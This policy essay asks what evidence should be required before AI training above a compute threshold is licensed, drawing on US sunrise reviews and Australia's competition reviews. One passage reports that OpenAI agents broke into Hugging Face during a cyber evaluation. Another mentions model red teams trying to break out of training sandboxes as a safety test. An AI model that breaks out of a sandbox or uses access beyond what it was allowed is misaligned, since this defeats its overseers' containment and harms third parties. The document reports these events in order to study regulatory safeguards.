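# What Evidence Should Be Required Before AI Training Is Licensed Above a Compute Threshold

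## Licences, compute thresholds and kinds of evidence

A licence is permission that a person or company must obtain to lawfully start or continue an activity. Governments license banks, airlines, power stations and drug makers. So far, the United States does not license the training of AI models, in which computers adjust billions of numerical values until a model performs well on its data.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would require companies to get government authorization to develop or distribute certain advanced models and approval before deploying them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, as the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026)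 notes. Other proposals use a compute threshold, which sets developers' obligations by the amount of computation that goes into a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, describes a 2024 proposal under which developers of high-compute models would have to submit a safety plan and receive a permit before training or deployment. Developers of lower-compute models would only have to pre-register and run benchmarks.

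Extending licensing to an activity that did not need a licence before makes that activity unlawful until an official approves it, so many legal systems ask for evidence first. Some US states, for instance, ask for proof of harm before they license a new occupation.

### The ladder of regulation

Lawmakers have many tools weaker than a licence, and writers on regulation usually rank them by strictness. The levels that matter most for AI are disclosure, notification, registration, certification and the licence itself.

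A disclosure rule requires a company to publish information, after which it may proceed without anyone's approval. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, is mainly a disclosure rule. It covers companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that these companies would have to publish information about those models, write plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent verification.

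Under a notification rule, a company sends the information to an authority, which need not reply. In the European Union, a company whose model passes the compute threshold must notify the European Commission (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required notice of ongoing or planned development above a higher threshold.

Washington State Legislature's *RCW 18.118.020* gives unusually clear definitions of the stricter forms of regulation for business professions. Registration requires practitioners to file a formal notice before they offer any service, giving their name and address and the location and nature of the business. It involves no test of competence. Certification is voluntary. A public body recognises people who have met set qualifications and lets them call themselves "certified", but uncertified people may still do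 the same work. A licence is permission to do work that would be unlawful without it.

Rankings of these options differ in the middle. A checklist from the State of Oklahoma ranks thirteen, starting with market competition and customer ratings and ending with the licence. It treats government certification as more restrictive than registration, even though Washington's version of certification is voluntary. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by researchers from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, puts voluntary certification at the bottom, then compulsory standards that an authority enforces with fines after the fact, and then the licence.

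A rule's name can also mislead readers about how strict it is. Experimental aircraft in the US need a special "certification" before anyone may test them, so this certification is a licence in the sense used here. Laboratories "register" with the US Federal Select Agent Program, which covers dangerous pathogens and toxins, but the program also imposes security risk assessments, handling rules and inspections. A rule's place on the ladder depends on whether the activity may start before an official approves it.

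The form of regulation should depend on the problem. *The Inverted Pyramid* (2017), published by the Institute for Justice, a group that campaigns and litigates against occupational licensing, sets out ten alternatives to licensing. The institute's *Recommendations for Reform* advises inspections where the worry is sanitation, and compulsory bonding or insurance where customers could lose a lot of money. The same reasoning applies to AI. If the only problem is that officials do not know who is training what, requiring developers to notify them solves it. If the worry is theft of a finished model, compulsory security standards with inspections may be enough. The case for a licence is strongest where the harm could occur before an inspector arrives and no fine could undo it.

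### The regulator's case and the applicant's case

Any licence involves two bodies of evidence, which people often confuse when debating AI. The regulator has to show that training runs of a certain kind are dangerous enough, and existing rules weak enough, that nobody should start one without permission. The applicant has to show that a particular run or model, with its safeguards, is acceptably safe.

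Evidence for refusing one developer a licence cannot replace evidence for requiring licences at all, or vice versa. Sloppy safety documents give an official good grounds to refuse the developer who wrote them, but they don't show that the whole industry needs a licence. If most developers already write good documents voluntarily, the regulator's case for licensing may even get weaker, because it becomes harder to say what a licence would add.

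The applicant's case usually takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Britain formally introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). A safety case has claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. For example, an applicant might claim that a model cannot reach the live internet while it trains, and argue that several independent barriers stand in the way and that the rest would hold if one failed. The evidence would be test results for each barrier. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes measures that could go into such a case: sandboxes, virtual machines, a perimeter that cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet, and teams of the company's strongest models that try to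 break out.

It is easy to leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues point to one published AI framework in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no explanation of why the evidence is enough. Their larger complaint is that most AI safety cases start from a finished model and argue that tests found nothing alarming, whereas in aviation or nuclear power a safety case begins with the design and continues until decommissioning. They note that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the explanation. They also warn of "paper safety", where the safety case becomes a rubber stamp.

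OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, since the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard to reach when each new level of capability brings new behaviour. A regulator who required a full safety case for a licence today might be asking for a document that a leading applicant does not yet claim it can write.

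### Burden and standard of proof

The burden of proof determines who must produce the evidence, and so who loses if it is missing, while the standard of proof determines how strong the evidence must be. Civil courts generally require a claim to be more likely true than not, and criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Legislatures may act on much weaker evidence unless a constitution or statute prevents them.

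Extending licensing to AI training shifts the burden of proof from those who want the licensing requirement to the developer, who must then make the case for every run. Under Washington's statute on regulating professions, any interested party who proposes such regulation is called the "applicant group" and has to justify it. Once a licence is required, a doubt that would previously have left the developer free to proceed keeps the run from starting. This is a large change to make by statute, and it is the main reason to treat the regulator's case for licensing as seriously as the developer's case for a licence.

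*The Inverted Pyramid* calls for systematic, empirical evidence of harm before a government imposes an occupational rule. Anderljung and colleagues, who would reserve licences for the most dangerous kinds of AI work, ask only for evidence of a "potential risk" of large-scale harm and for signs that other kinds of regulation would fall short. Their standard is much easier to meet. The standards differ partly because of politics and partly because there is less evidence to collect about AI. Regulators of an occupation can count years of complaints about thousands of practitioners, while frontier training runs are few and the gravest harms that people fear from them have not happened.

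A simple cost-benefit rule shows why a lower standard can be defensible. Let p be the probability, under lighter rules, of a harm of size H. Let r be the share of that harm which a licence would prevent, and C the cost of licensing over the same period. A licence is then worth having if

p × r × H > C.

With invented figures of $100 billion for H, one half for r and $1 billion for C, the licence pays for itself once p exceeds 2%. No civil court would treat a 2% chance as proof that something will happen. The rule is also easy to abuse, because anyone who can choose H can justify almost any licence, and r is often a guess. So even if the standard for p is low, the regulator still needs to produce evidence for H, r and C.

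### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is a quantity, not a speed, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares it to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

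For most large language models a rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). The six is the work per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more. In designs that use only some of their parameters for any one token, N counts only the active ones.

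Suppose a developer trains a model of 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is roughly what 95,000 A100 chips could do in a week at full rated speed, which they do not reach in practice. The run is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and well below the 10^26 that US state laws use. With 8 trillion tokens, the same model would need 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold. To reach 10^26 with the original 15 trillion tokens, the model would need about 1.1 trillion parameters.

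The method of counting compute matters when a training run is close to a threshold. The EU's AI Act counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data along with pre-training, the initial run on a broad dataset. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added only around 1%, and about 14% in the largest case they cite for a general model. But an extra 14% would push a pre-training run of 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP over the EU threshold. Their advice also looks dated because it would leave out reinforcement learning runs, which OpenAI now singles out for safety documentation.

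Regulators like to use compute as a trigger, the measurable fact that brings an activity under a rule, because developers can estimate it before training and outsiders such as cloud providers can verify it. Whether compute identifies the risky models is disputed. Heim and Koessler recommend it as an initial filter that leads to notification and closer study, and accept precautionary measures based on it if regulators can later lift them. Catching a harmless model is a more serious mistake when the threshold triggers a licence requirement, which can delay the training run, than when it triggers notification, which means some paperwork for the developer.

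### Licensing development and licensing release

A government can require permission to train a model, to release it, or both. It can also license the company instead of each training run or model. Anderljung and colleagues compare a release licence to drug regulation, where a company may sell a medicine only after proper testing. They suggest conditions for a development licence such as security against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before a new training run.

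They argue that a release licence might not be enough, because a model can be stolen or leaked before release. Staff and paid testers also use models long before the public does, and some models may never go on general sale. Events have since strengthened the argument. In August 2026 METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation that July. OpenAI has since tightened its safeguards for training and testing, and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment and another before external deployment. These reviews are not licences, because the reviewers belong to the company and its foundation.

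What a release licence would cover depends on how deployment is defined. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) includes applying a system to real-world tasks, even inside the company that built it. Senate bill S. 2938 of 2025, in the copy at congress.wiki, defines "deploy" as providing access outside the developer's custody, including through open-source release. A release licence based on the bill's definition would not cover internal use.

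Development and release licences also rely on different evidence. An official deciding on release can have the model tested, but one deciding on a training run has no finished model to test and must rely on the planned compute, the developer's security, and the behaviour of earlier models. Compute thresholds therefore suit development licences better than release licences, where officials can sort models by their test results.

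### Five questions for an extension

Five questions serve here as the yardstick for any proposal to extend a licence. They come from no single statute.

1. What harm does the activity cause or threaten?
2. Does the trigger pick out the harmful activity?
3. Why are present law and lighter rules not enough?
4. Would a licence reduce the harm?
5. Is that reduction worth the cost?

People tend to argue about the first and third questions and assume the answer to the fourth, which needs evidence about the regulator as well as the technology. A licence can fail even where the danger is real and the lighter rules are weak, for example because the authority cannot judge the safety cases it receives. Anderljung and colleagues warn that a regulator without enough expertise may come under the influence of the companies it oversees, and that a badly designed regime could burden research that makes AI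 safer.

The answers will change as models and safeguards do, so every regime also needs a review date and the data to conduct the review. A discussion draft that two House members released in June 2026 provides both, although it proposes no licence for training. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft's transparency and audit duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Independent auditors would check the largest developers every six months, so Congress would have several rounds of audits to read before deciding whether to renew.

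## US states: proof of harm before a new occupational licence

Since the mid-1970s, some US states have put questions much like these five to anyone who wants an occupation licensed for the first time. In a process called sunrise review, an official body studies the proposal and reports on it before the legislature votes (sunset review covers licences already in force). *Too Many Licenses?* (Sanchez, Pohl and Knepper, 2022), the first comprehensive study of the practice, found 22 states with such laws and examined 15 whose officials had produced written reports.

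### From application to vote

A review starts with an application in seven of the 15 states. In Colorado, anyone with ten supporting signatures may apply. Kansas, which reviews only health occupations, requires a hundred signatures and $1,000. In six other states, including Georgia and Hawaii, a bill in the legislature triggers the review. Requests usually come from within the occupation. Trade and professional associations started 83% of the reviews in which Sanchez and colleagues could identify who made the request, and consumers started 4%.

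States assign the review to civil servants, auditors or legislators. In Colorado, a six-person office in the Department of Regulatory Agencies has more than ten months for each report. Hawaii uses its state auditor, who serves an eight-year term and can be removed only for cause. Arizona used legislative committees, which finished a review in one to a few meetings.

State law sets the criteria for the review. Georgia's statute had five, listed in the Georgia Occupational Regulation Review Council's *House Bill 363* (2013). The first was whether unregulated practice "may harm or endanger the health, safety, and welfare of citizens of the state", with a potential for harm that is "recognizable and not remote". The others were whether the work requires special skill that the public needs assurance of, whether citizens have other protection, whether the overall economic effect would be positive,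 and whether anything short of state regulation would be enough. Colorado's test is a little stricter. It requires that unlicensed practice "clearly harms or endangers" the public and that the potential for harm is not "remote or dependent upon tenuous argument".

All 15 states require some showing of harm. Ten set roughly this standard, three require the harm to be significant or substantial, and Hawaii and Maine accept potential harm. Six states also ask for evidence of past harm. Florida, for example, asks proponents to describe complaints from the previous three years.

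Every state provides for some review of costs and benefits, but none calls for a formal economic analysis. Reviewers rarely if ever attempt one, perhaps because there is almost no data on individual small occupations. Nine states require reviewers to recommend the least restrictive rule that would address the harm. Arizona's statute lets reviewers ask the fourth of the five questions, which is how far regulation can "reasonably be expected" to reduce the specific problems that proponents describe.

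In 13 of the 15 states, the burden of proof falls on those proposing a licence. Kansas sets the strictest standard, "clear and convincing evidence", which is higher than the usual civil standard. But applicants there need only prove that unregulated practice "can harm or endanger" the public and that the potential for harm is recognisable and not remote. A legislature could do the same for AI by requiring strong evidence that a serious harm is possible, without requiring evidence that it has already happened.

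Eleven states require a written report, but it is not binding. The legislature may create a licence against the reviewer's advice or without a review. Arizona's reviews of health occupations have been optional since 2018.

### What reviewers accept as evidence

Reviewers mostly look for complaints. Brian Tobias, who runs Colorado's office, told Sanchez and colleagues that his staff want specific complaints about conduct that would merit disciplinary action if the person held a licence. His staff search both inside and outside Colorado. Virginia's guidelines for health occupations direct reviewers to malpractice claim rates. Other offices read court filings, cease-and-desist orders and online reviews, and a few run their own surveys.

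Vermont's reviewers look at disciplinary records from states that already license the occupation, and at lawsuits and insurance claims, to learn what goes wrong and how often. A neighbouring state's decision to license the occupation is much weaker evidence. In 1999 a Virginia board reviewing electrologists, who remove hair with electric current, wrote that it was worried about pressure from national trade associations and from surrounding states that already regulated the occupation.

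Careful reviewers give little weight to anecdotes, isolated incidents and warnings about what might happen. In the four states that recommended new licences least often (among those with more than a few reviews), reviewers nearly always looked for documented harm that was "substantial and systematic", a stricter standard than the statutes set. Hawaii's law requires only potential harm, yet its auditor recommended a licence in just 14% of reviews. An AI statute that copied Hawaii's wording might therefore produce fewer licences than its drafters expected.

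Reviewers also turn down licences for work that is clearly dangerous. Dialysis technicians run the machines that clean the blood of people with kidney failure. For a 2006 review, staff of the Colorado office interviewed patients, technicians and federal officials, spoke to administrators in states with licences and visited clinics around Denver. They accepted that the procedure was life-threatening but found no evidence that a licence would lower the risk. The complaints were mostly about infection control and quality of care, and the department did not trace them to technicians' skills or training. Colorado's legislature eventually licensed the technicians anyway, as did three other states.

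### How often reviewers said no, and how often legislatures listened

Sanchez and colleagues gathered 397 reports from 1985 to 2017. Some reports covered several occupations, and counting each occupation separately gave 494 reviews. About 80% of the reviews did not recommend a licence, and 54% concluded that no new regulation of any kind was needed. Even among reviews of health occupations, 75% did not recommend a licence.

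Besides rejections, the 80% includes the 7% of reviews with no firm recommendation, usually because the reviewers felt they had too little information, and another 6% in which the reviewers preferred to keep or amend a licence already covering the work.

These figures from Sanchez and colleagues show that legislatures favoured licences more than their reviewers did. The figures include both new licences and separate licences for people whom a broader licence already covered.

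| State | Reviews | Reviewers recommended a licence | Legislature had enacted one by 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 36 | 72% | 64% |
| Colorado | 145 | 10% | 39% |
| Georgia | 38 | 16% | 26% |
| Hawaii | 44 | 14% | 48% |
| Washington | 49 | 14% | 49% |
| All 15 states | 494 | 20% | 41% |

Legislatures declined 189 (69%) of the 273 new licences that reviewers had not supported, and enacted the other 84. The study's headline figure of 65% must come from a different count. The reviews may also have delayed the licences they did not prevent. Legislatures that licensed an occupation against advice did so nearly eight years after the first review on average, compared with about two years where the reviewer had recommended licensing.

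The study somewhat overstates how often legislators went against negative reviews. Sanchez and colleagues checked each occupation's status only in 2018 and applied it to every earlier review of that occupation. If a legislature followed three negative reviews but licensed the occupation after a fourth, all four count as ending in a licence. Colorado's figure falls from 39% to 26% when each occupation counts once, because associations there often sought repeat reviews.

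The reviews' effect on legislation is also unclear. Legislatures enacted 73% of proposed new licences when the reviewer recommended them and 36% when the reviewer saw no need for regulation. The reviews may have persuaded legislators, or legislators may have independently judged the same proposals to be weak. The study does not compare these states with states that lack sunrise laws, and Sanchez and colleagues raise the possibility that a formal review gives associations a clearer path to a licence, which is consistent with Arizona's figures.

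### What selection could do to the figures

The Institute for Justice, the anti-licensing group that published the study, also represented the plaintiffs in the Georgia case below (*Georgia Lactation Consultants*). Its numbers should therefore be checked, though the recommendations in them came from state officials, and the researchers collected every report they could get instead of picking a sample.

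Colorado supplies 29% of the reviews and rarely recommends a licence. Excluding Colorado would raise the share of reviews recommending one from 20% to about 24%. Repeat applications also lower the figure, because reviewers nearly always refused an occupation the first time. Counting only the last review of each occupation in each state raises the share recommending a new licence from 18% to about 21%. With either adjustment, most reviews still don't recommend a licence. Missing reports are harder to correct for. Kansas need not keep its reports for more than five years and could supply only three, and Florida's seven all date from 1993 and 1994.

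The institute's claim that more rigorous reviews recommend fewer licences deserves more caution, because its own researchers judged the rigour. A researcher who takes scepticism about licensing as a sign of rigour would find the same pattern however good or bad the reviews were. West Virginia, whose reports they rated as rigorous, recommended licences in 30% of its reviews.

A larger selection effect came from which occupations were reviewed at all. States had licensed doctors, nurses and lawyers long before 1985, so the reviews mostly covered occupations that legislatures had left alone for decades, often with good reason. The people asking for licences were mostly insiders who stood to gain from keeping competitors out. The 80% is therefore a poor guide to the odds that a licence for some quite new activity would be justified. The suspicion of insiders is more relevant to AI. Some people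 who worked for AI companies helped write the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues, and a sunrise reviewer would want to know which developers could afford the licence it proposes.

### Georgia's lactation consultants

In 2013 Georgia legislators introduced House Bill 363 to license people who help mothers breastfeed. Two private certificates were common in the state. International Board Certified Lactation Consultants had taken college courses and done at least 300 hours of clinical work, while Certified Lactation Counselors had taken a 45-hour course and passed an exam. In general only the consultants could get a licence, and once the law took effect most of the others could no longer do the work for pay. At the time Georgia had 335 consultants and 826 counselors.

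The Georgia Occupational Regulation Review Council sent a questionnaire to the group behind the bill, took evidence from hospitals, insurers and professional bodies, and sent staff to watch consultants work in an Atlanta hospital. On the first criterion, it accepted that untrained helpers could cause harm but found "No Substantive Evidence Of Harm". It had asked the Better Business Bureau, the state consumer protection office and the insurance department for complaints, but none of them could supply any because nobody tracked them.

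The council agreed that the work needed training, but noted that the private certificates were already evidence of that training and expected a licence to add only nominal protection. It could not work out the overall economic effect, though it calculated that one visit to a licensed consultant for every mother on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, would cost $12.58 million. It also saw that the bill could do harm by barring the counselors, who made up most of the people doing the work. The council voted unanimously against the bill, although the bill's lead sponsor, Representative Sharon Cooper, held one of its two legislative seats.

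The bill failed. In 2016 the legislature passed a substantially similar one, which the council never reviewed. Mary Jackson, a hospital counselor, learned from her supervisor that she could not keep doing her job. She and a non-profit group sued in 2018, and the state agreed not to enforce the law during the case.

On 31 May 2023 the Georgia Supreme Court struck down the state's licensing law for lactation care. In *Raffensperger v. Jackson et al*, Chief Justice Boggs (2023) wrote that the state constitution protects the right to pursue a lawful occupation, and that restrictions on it must be reasonably necessary for public health, safety or some other part of the general welfare. The court found "no evidence of harm to the public" from unlicensed lactation care, according to Reason's *Rejoice Georgians*.

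The council and the court reached the same view of the evidence, but they placed the burden of proof on different sides. The council required the licence's supporters to justify it, and the lack of complaints on file counted against them. In court, the challengers had to show that an existing law violated their rights, and they succeeded after five years. The council will not review Georgia's next licensing proposal, because the legislature repealed the review law thirty days before the ruling.

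### Harms that leave no complaints

Sunrise review works best on harms that have already happened, happen often, and are traceable to a particular practitioner. Botched wiring is a good example, because the customer knows who did the work and a few hundred such jobs make a pattern.

A rare disaster leaves no such pattern of complaints, and if it has never happened before, the first recorded harm would be the disaster itself. If an activity carries a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of twenty years in a row without one is 0.99^20, or about 82%. A reviewer looking for complaints would most likely find none, just as they would for a perfectly safe activity.

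The statutory wording adds to the difficulty. Arguments that an AI training run could end in catastrophe usually involve several steps, such as a dangerous capability, a security failure and then misuse or loss of control, so a reviewer applying Colorado's test could fairly call the harm "remote" or "dependent upon tenuous argument". The wording is useful because trade associations can always describe a frightening accident that only a licence would prevent, but it screens out unlikely catastrophes along with invented ones. Colorado lets its office, acting with the legislature's research council, skip the review if they find an imminent threat to public safety. This exception helps much less with a danger that is unlikely in any given year than with one that is already visible.

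Georgia had no complaints on file simply because no agency collected them. The state could have had hospitals report complaints for a few years and then reviewed the evidence again. Waiting would have done little damage because the harms were small and mostly reversible. Compulsory incident reports could provide similar evidence about the more common failures of AI systems, but they would provide less evidence about a catastrophe that has no smaller versions to report.

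Colorado's dialysis review is a better model for that kind of risk. The office accepted that the danger was real, then asked whether licensing technicians would reduce it. Regulators could ask the same question about AI training without a record of past disasters, but they would need to explain how a disaster would unfold and at what point refusing a licence could stop it.

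## Australia: reviewing laws already in force

Sunrise review tests a licence only before it starts. Most licences are older than any such test, and one that made sense when a legislature passed it may make less sense twenty years later. To address both problems, Australia's federal, state and territory governments adopted the National Competition Policy in April 1995, and each agreed to review its existing laws that restricted competition. These included licensing laws, because they keep people without a licence out of a market. The reviews had to cover the rules for plumbers, pharmacists, taxis and liquor shops, along with laws that gave farm marketing boards a monopoly.

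### The same test for old and new laws

Under clause 5 of the Council of Australian Governments' *Competition Principles Agreement* (1995), a law "should not restrict competition unless it can be demonstrated" that its benefits to the community as a whole outweigh its costs and that its objectives can only be achieved by restricting competition. A licence whose benefits far exceed its costs would still fail the second condition if inspections or voluntary certification could achieve the same objectives.

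Anyone proposing a new law that restricted competition had to supply evidence that it met the same test. At least once every ten years, governments also had to review the restrictions they kept.

This wording puts the burden of proof on those who want to keep a restriction, so a law should be repealed if the evidence for keeping it is missing. The Productivity Commission's *Review of National Competition Policy Reforms* (2005), an assessment of the programme by the federal government's economic advisory body, notes that this reverses the usual practice of making those who want to change a law show that the change is worthwhile. Governments accepted the reversal because theory and evidence suggested that removing such restrictions usually helps the public. They also knew that those who gain from a restriction have the strongest motive to defend it, while its costs to everyone else are harder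 to see.

The commission was less sure about laws with social or environmental aims. Its general rule was to put the burden of proof on whoever favours the outcome that initially looks more problematic, and it conceded that the choice was close for these laws. It still recommended the same burden of proof in every review, partly because Western Australian treasury officials had warned that having two would confuse reviewers. That is a weak reason where mistakes are hard to reverse. A reviewer with doubts about Western Australia's controls on potato marketing can recommend repeal fairly safely, since parliament can restore them if the results are bad. But wrongly repealing a licence that prevents disasters could do damage that no later law would undo.

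### Two licensing regimes under review

Under the agreement, reviewers should clarify the law's objective, identify how it restricts competition, and analyse the effects on competition and the wider economy. They should then weigh the costs against the benefits and consider other ways to get the same result, including some that need no legislation. The factors they consider include safety, equity, regional employment and consumers' interests, with no fixed weights. The reviewers make a recommendation, and the government decides.

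Pharmacies show how this worked in practice. Pharmacists need a licence, which takes a four-year degree and training on the job, but state laws also restricted ownership. In general only a pharmacist could own a pharmacy, and in most states and territories nobody could own more than four. The aim was to ensure that customers got sound advice about potentially harmful drugs. The restriction shut out supermarkets and other investors, and reportedly raised the cost of capital and so of dispensing. One alternative was to license the person who dispenses the medicine and let anyone own the shop. The Pharmacy Guild, which opposed relaxing the rules, commissioned a study that predicted other owners would care more about profit and sell people medicines they did not need.

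A national review in 2000 recommended removing the limit on the number of pharmacies but keeping the rule on who could own them. A working group of the Council of Australian Governments criticised the reviewers for ignoring evidence from overseas and from other health services that ownership rules were unnecessary. It backed their recommendations anyway, because it feared that faster change would be too disruptive. After the Prime Minister intervened, even the proposed changes to ownership were withdrawn. The Productivity Commission called for a new review of all pharmacy restrictions by 2008.

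A review can improve a licence without abolishing it, as happened with liquor licensing in New South Wales. Opponents of a new outlet could once argue that the neighbourhood already had enough outlets, which protected existing sellers. In 2004 the state replaced this test of need with an assessment of the outlet's likely social impact. Sellers still needed a licence, but officials now had to consider the harm alcohol might do instead of whether another shop was wanted.

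Governments kept many licences and had good arguments for doing so. They kept those for electricians and plumbers for safety, because customers can't easily judge the work and wiring mistakes can also hurt other people.

### Paying governments to finish

In 1996 the governments listed about 1,800 laws for review and gave themselves until 2000 to finish, but later moved the deadline three times. By June 2004, according to the Productivity Commission, they had reviewed 81% of the laws and made any changes that the policy required. The figure was 74% for the laws that mattered most to competition and 87% for the rest. A year later the total had reached about 85%, according to the National Competition Council's *Submission to the taskforce on reducing the regulatory burden on business* (2005).

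The council, the programme's independent assessor, reported on each government's progress and recommended penalties. The federal Treasurer then decided how much of a state's annual "competition payment" to withhold. The Australian Treasury calculated that the states and territories had received about A$4.9 billion from 1997–98 to the final assessment.

Serious penalties began only in 2003–04, when the Treasurer withheld about A$181 million, nearly a quarter of that year's payments. He permanently deducted some of this but only suspended about A$127 million. The Productivity Commission's figures imply that the states and territories recovered about two-thirds of the suspended money after they acted. Penalties in 2004–05 totalled about A$140 million, including permanent deductions that the Australian Government's *2005–06 Budget* (2005) put at A$26.3 million.

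New South Wales permanently lost A$12.7 million over its liquor laws in the first of those years and nothing over them in the second. Queensland, Western Australia, South Australia and the Northern Territory lost 5% of their payments over liquor in both years. Western Australia also gave up 10% two years in a row to keep its limits on shop opening hours. A government that cared enough about a restriction could keep it and accept the penalty.

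The council argued that reform would have been much slower without the payments. It had an interest in saying so, though New South Wales, which often disagreed with the council, also valued having an outside body hold governments to account. The compliance figures are less clear evidence of the payments' effect. Across all governments, the share of high-priority laws that complied rose from 56% to 74% between 2003 and 2004, as the large penalties took effect. But the federal government, which could neither earn nor lose payments, went from 33% to 60%, a bigger rise than in any state. It started from a low base and had more easy work left, so the payments may still have mattered. In 2004 only Western Australia had a worse overall record than the federal government.

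### Weak reviews and ignored ones

A law could count as complying even if the review behind it was poor. From 2000 the council had to accept any conclusion within the range that a properly constituted review could reasonably have reached. This kept the unelected council from dictating policy, which New South Wales had accused it of doing, but it also meant the council mainly checked the process.

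The review process varied widely. Industry members sat on some panels, and the New South Wales review of dairy laws split between industry and government members. The policy did not require governments to publish the reports, and they often withheld controversial ones. Some governments scheduled minor laws first. Twelve reviews were national so that several governments could settle a shared question together. By June 2004, the process was unfinished for all twelve.

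Governments also ignored findings they disliked. Australian law gave one exporter a monopoly on overseas wheat sales. In 2000 reviewers found that competition would probably bring net benefits, but thought it premature to end the monopoly before another inquiry in 2004. The terms of reference for the 2004 inquiry excluded the question of whether to keep the monopoly, and the minister received the full report in confidence. Every initial review of a state monopoly on compulsory motor-injury insurance recommended more competition, but by 2005 no government had changed its law to allow it. Some governments commissioned second reviews, which recommended keeping the monopolies.

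New laws were supposed to be easier to control than existing ones, because each needed evidence before it passed. The National Competition Council found that some official impact statements carefully measured costs and compared alternatives, while others looked like rushed justifications for decisions ministers had already made. It considered the independence of the office that checks the statements the most important safeguard. If a regulator proposing to license AI training merely had to produce an impact statement, either kind would meet the requirement.

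The council's 2005 assessment was its last under the original programme. Governments promised to finish the outstanding high-priority reviews, according to the Australian Treasury's *Australian Government National Competition Policy Report 2005-07*. They have since revived the policy. The Council on Federal Financial Relations' *Intergovernmental Agreement on National Competition Policy* (2024) still allows a government to restrict competition if it can demonstrate that doing so is in the public interest. An Australian licence for AI training would keep some developers out of the market, so a government proposing one would probably have to meet this test. The reforms are again backed by funding, now A$900 million, according to the Victorian Department of Treasury and Finance's *Revitalisation of National Competition Policy*.

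### Sunset dates and five-year reports

In Australia a law stayed in force if nobody reviewed it, though the state might lose money. US sunset laws, the first of which Colorado passed in 1976, reverse that default. The statute that creates a licensing board sets an expiry date, officials study the board before then, and the licensing requirement lapses unless the legislature votes to renew it. Legislators therefore can't avoid deciding whether to keep the requirement, the way Australian governments avoided the decision on wheat.

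The deadline creates risks of its own. Licence holders know the date and have good reason to lobby for renewal, while the people kept out by the licensing requirement may not be organised. A legislature deadlocked over something else could also let a useful requirement lapse by accident. For a requirement meant to prevent a catastrophe, a short automatic extension would reduce that risk, provided the legislature could not use it repeatedly to avoid a vote.

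British post-implementation reviews are less strict. Under the Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015, ministers who make regulations affecting business must normally include a duty to review them, with the first report usually due within five years. Reviewers assess whether the regulations achieved their objectives, whether those objectives still make sense and whether lighter regulation could achieve them. But the regulations stay in force whatever the reviewers conclude, and the department that wrote them usually does the review. The duty covers only rules that ministers make under powers from Parliament, so a licensing requirement written into an Act would need its own review clause.

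If the first review report is due after five years, a compute threshold set just before a jump in training efficiency could be out of date well before then. An earlier review would help only if the regulator had already collected evidence for it.

### What would have happened without the licence

A reviewer wants to know how much harm a licence prevented. If Y₁ is the harm that occurred with the licence and Y₀ is the harm that would have occurred without it, the licence prevented Y₀ − Y₁. The share prevented, (Y₀ − Y₁)/Y₀, is the r in the cost-benefit rule given earlier. The reviewer can observe Y₁ but not Y₀, which is the harm in a counterfactual world where nobody needed a licence but everything else was the same.

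Comparing harm before and after a licence starts or ends is a poor way to measure the licence's effect, because other things change too. A comparison group helps account for those changes. Suppose two states license electricians and one stops. Its rate of electrical fires rises from 10 to 12 per 100,000 homes, while the rate in the state that kept the licence rises from 10 to 11. If we looked only at the first state, we would attribute two extra fires per 100,000 homes to the change in the law, but one of them would probably have happened anyway. Even the estimate of one extra fire assumes that nothing else affected the two states differently.

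Several Australian states ended their grain-marketing monopolies while others kept them, which allowed comparisons between the two groups. A study for the National Competition Council found no material fall in export prices where the monopolies had ended, which is evidence that the monopolies had not been getting farmers higher prices. The Grains Council replied that results from other grains did not apply to wheat, for which it claimed an average benefit of A$13 a tonne.

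The evidence is weaker for the programme as a whole. The Productivity Commission estimated that productivity gains and price changes in six infrastructure industries had permanently raised national output by 2.5%. It credited the competition policy with an important part of this, but said it could not explicitly link particular reforms to the improvement in the economy. The estimate also provides little evidence about licences, since much of it concerns industries such as electricity and telecommunications.

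A national licence for AI training would be even harder to evaluate because it would apply in every state, leaving none for comparison, and few companies would need it. Runs just below the compute threshold might be a poor comparison group, since developers could shrink a run to avoid the licence and smaller runs may be less dangerous anyway. If no catastrophe occurred in the first five years, that could be because the licence worked or because there was nothing for it to prevent.

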